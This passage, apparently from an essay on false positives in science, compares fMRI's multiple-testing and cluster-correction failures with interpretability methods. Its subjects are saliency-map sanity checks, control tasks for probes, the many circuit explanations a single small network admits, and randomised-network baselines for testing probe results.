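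The analysis found 16 active voxels out of 8,064. The threshold lets through one inactive voxel in a thousand, so about eight would be expected by chance. Sixteen is not surprising either, because the software blurs the images slightly, which makes false positives cluster. Running many tests produces some positive results by chance, and when Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a much looser threshold.

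The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 50,000 voxels, a threshold of 0.05 becomes one in a million. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* calls this far too conservative, because it treats neighbouring voxels as independent and misses real activity. A common alternative is to test whole clusters. The software first marks every voxel above a preliminary threshold, then checks whether any clump of them is larger than chance would produce, which requires a model of how noise clumps.

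*Cluster failure* (2016), by Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson, tested standard cluster methods on scans of people who were resting. The researchers made up task timings and ran 3 million group analyses, looking for activity linked to tasks nobody had performed. A correct method should have found activity in 5 per cent of the analyses. With a loose preliminary threshold of 0.01, the standard methods could find it in 50 per cent or more. A threshold of 0.001 brought the rate much closer to 5 per cent, though it was usually still too high. In real scans, the noise in distant voxels is more alike than these methods assume. A permutation test, which reshuffles the data many times to learn how large clusters get by chance, mostly gave the right rate.

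The article itself wrongly implied that the problem affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies. Nichols posted a correction on the NISOx blog, in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). He roughly estimated that 3,500 papers had used the loose threshold and 13,000 had made no correction for multiple tests. The journal at first refused to print a correction because the error was one of interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed.

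*Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* replied that the cluster method fails only with a low preliminary threshold, and that this was already well known. Other critics thought the invented tasks were unrealistic, but the error rates did not fall when Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) tried more realistic ones in *Cluster failure revisited*. Controls also have assumptions that need checking. The permutation test, which Eklund and his colleagues preferred, had given too many false positives in some analyses of a single group of people. It gave the right rate on every dataset only after they cleaned the scans and used a two-sided test.

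### Heat maps from random networks

Interpretability's equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights. One of its first uses was to test *saliency maps*, which colour the pixels of a picture according to how much each affects a network's output. These maps often look convincing because they outline the object in the picture, but a program that only traces edges would outline it too.

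*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared each map with the one the same method gave after the network's weights were randomised. It randomised all the layers at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or one layer at a time with the others left intact. For a network that computes only *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, the simplest saliency map is the pair of weights (*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>), so new weights give a new map. A map that hardly changes reflects the input image rather than what the network has learned, and some methods produced such maps.

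Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image network, found that the maps changed a good deal when the weights were changed, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But the test shows only that the map depends on the weights, so a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass.

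*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of a check depends on the pictures, so even a failure can be misleading. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, maps for trained and random networks may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The study therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight only the object that determines the answer. Guided backpropagation, which had done poorly on the original test, passed this version.

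### Labels that mean nothing

A probe for truth or grammar is itself trained, so its success may be due to its own capacity to learn rather than to anything in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on a control task, in which each word has an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Nothing about the language predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

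Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 95 per cent accuracy and gets 90 per cent of the arbitrary labels right, while another scores 93 and 60 per cent. The second is better evidence that the network represents parts of speech, although it identifies them slightly less accurately. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy on parts of speech. This is a good reason for the field to prefer linear probes, whether or not features are really directions.

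Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that got about 94 per cent of the parts of speech right and 74 per cent of the arbitrary labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The tests probably disagreed because a control task depends on the network more than it seems to. If the activation vector identifies the word, a probe can look up the word's label, however arbitrary.

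The most informative controls are therefore designed for a particular study. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activation vectors from a language model's written reasoning. Each probe predicted whether transplanting a vector would help the model solve a task. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early its vector came. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position and trained a control probe on them. Purely random labels would not have been enough, because they would also have removed the link between label and position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

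### Tens of thousands of accounts of one small network

Researchers who study circuits usually do more than train a probe. They remove everything outside the proposed circuit and check that the circuit alone still does the task. This test is less strict than it sounds, because many different circuits can pass it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network on XOR, the task from the two-unit example at the start. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly without the rest of the network. When they described what each unit does as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of about 536 consistent descriptions per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the same network.

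They also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for a place in the network that carries it out. To test a match, they changed one of the algorithm's intermediate values and the corresponding activations in the network, then checked that both gave the same output. They tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who removes B finds that A does the task alone, and one who removes A finds that B does it alone. The table shows the output each account predicts.

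| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only A matters" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only B matters" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Both matter" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns can't distinguish the three accounts. Choosing the simplest doesn't help, because two are equally simple and both are wrong. Forcing the units to particular values does identify the correct account here. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will be enough. The 159 matches had already passed a test of this kind, and Stander's interventions on the networks that combine card shuffles also failed to single out one account.

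Many of the 45,543 explanations probably differ only in details, such as an extra connection. But when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network then has less spare capacity.

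These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. If two explanations predict a network's behaviour equally well, an engineer may be happy with either, which is reasonable as long as the network stays in familiar conditions. But someone who believes that only unit A matters, and switches it off to prevent an unwanted output, will find that unit B still produces it.

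### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that these failures share a remedy. An explanation of a network is an estimate from limited data, like an opinion poll result, and researchers should report it as one. They should state exactly what they want to explain and which kinds of explanation they allow. They should then report how well the best explanation fits and how much it varies between seeds, datasets and choices of analysis. If several fit equally well, they should report all of them. Collecting more data of the same kind makes estimates less uncertain, but it can't decide between explanations that make the same predictions about that data.

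They should also compare the result with what the same method finds in randomised networks. If a probe is trained on *B* random networks as well as the real one, then

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

For instance, if 3 out of 100 random networks match the real one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. The test can need little compute, since 20 random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches the real one.

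The paper tried this on BERT, an older language model, using probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed this test.

The other layers can still contain information about grammar or sentiment. The sparse autoencoders trained on random networks showed that much of the information in the words survives random layers, and the word "awful" alone suggests a negative review. The randomised baseline discounts such information, so it is suitable for testing claims about what training has added, but not claims about what a probe can read.

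A third experiment makes the choice of baseline clearer. The paper trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, and scored them by the share of the variation they explained. Probes on the model's word vectors, before the first layer, already scored about 0.45. When the paper kept these vectors but randomised all the layers after them, the score fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was well beyond chance. The word vectors are learned in training, so the map of the world is not an artefact, but most of it comes from these vectors and the later layers add only a little.

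A strict baseline can also hide a real but small effect. Suppose that random networks score 0.78 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that training raises the score to 0.80. About one in six random networks will score at least that high, so a test on one trained network will miss the improvement. If researchers train 16 networks with different seeds and the scores vary by the same amount, the standard error of their average will be only 0.005, and the improvement will be clear. A failed test on one network is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing. Using several seeds would help, but few groups can afford to train a large language model 16 times.

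The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce ideas rather than test them. This seems right, because many real patterns look weak at first. But an exploratory finding becomes a problem when someone announces it as a fact about all networks.

Similarity scores need tests on cases where the answer is known, as well as on shuffled data. Theiss's group built networks that compute the same function but have very different similarity tables. These networks could serve as a benchmark, since they should score as equal on a measure of shared computation.

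### Advice, defaults and rules

The proposals in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* are recommendations, so they work only if researchers choose to follow them. Legarreta, Schiavi and colleagues (2026), some of whom belong to the standards unit of the International Society for Tractography, also make recommendations in *What needs to be standardized for reliable, reproducible, and robust tractography?* Turning either set into requirements would take someone who can reject papers, such as a journal editor.

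Legarreta and colleagues recommend written procedures for scanning, common file formats, quality checks at every stage and shared tests of accuracy. Some of these measures are meant to prevent ordinary errors. For example, some file formats measure a voxel's position from its centre and others from its corner, so a program that assumes the wrong one will shift every pathway by half a voxel. They expect the shared tests to take substantial effort, partly because there is still no human brain with fully known wiring to test against. They also warn against standardising newer machine-learning methods too early, while researchers still need to try different approaches.

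*Considerations and recommendations from the ISMRM Diffusion Study Group* (Schilling, Howard and colleagues, 2025) covers scans of preserved tissue and their comparison with microscopy. The debate over the brain grid lacked this kind of evidence in 2012.

Practice can lag far behind advice. According to Legarreta and colleagues, surgeons who use tractography to plan operations still mostly rely on diffusion tensor imaging, largely because commercial navigation systems support it. This older technique finds only one direction per voxel. In fMRI, the need to correct for multiple tests was well known, but *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count by Carp in which 41 per cent of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction.

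Software defaults may change researchers' habits faster than guidelines do. *Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database* tracked a decade of studies that pool results from many brain-imaging experiments. In 2016, a stricter statistical correction replaced an older one as the most common. That year, an influential paper recommended the stricter method and a widely used program made it the default. A formal reporting guideline came only in 2018, too late to have started the change. The timing doesn't show whether the paper or the default mattered more, but the default also reached researchers who never read the paper.

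In interpretability, the older checks are still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* ran the saliency test seven years after Adebayo's group proposed it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents control tasks as a standard way to tell whether a probe's accuracy is meaningful. These examples don't show how common such checks are, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives one sign that the practice is patchy. Researchers who match algorithms to networks typically report accuracy as a single number with no margin of error, even though they often use a search that involves chance and test only a sample of interventions.

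Computing demands are a poor reason to leave out the basic controls. Shuffling labels or randomising a few layers doesn't require retraining the model, and researchers can estimate the margin of error from activations already recorded. Programs for training probes could run a shuffled control by default and print its score next to the real one. Much more computation is needed to repeat the training with new seeds, or to vary every setting and report all the runs, as Schaeffer's group did with navigation networks. For the largest language models, only the companies that train them can do either.
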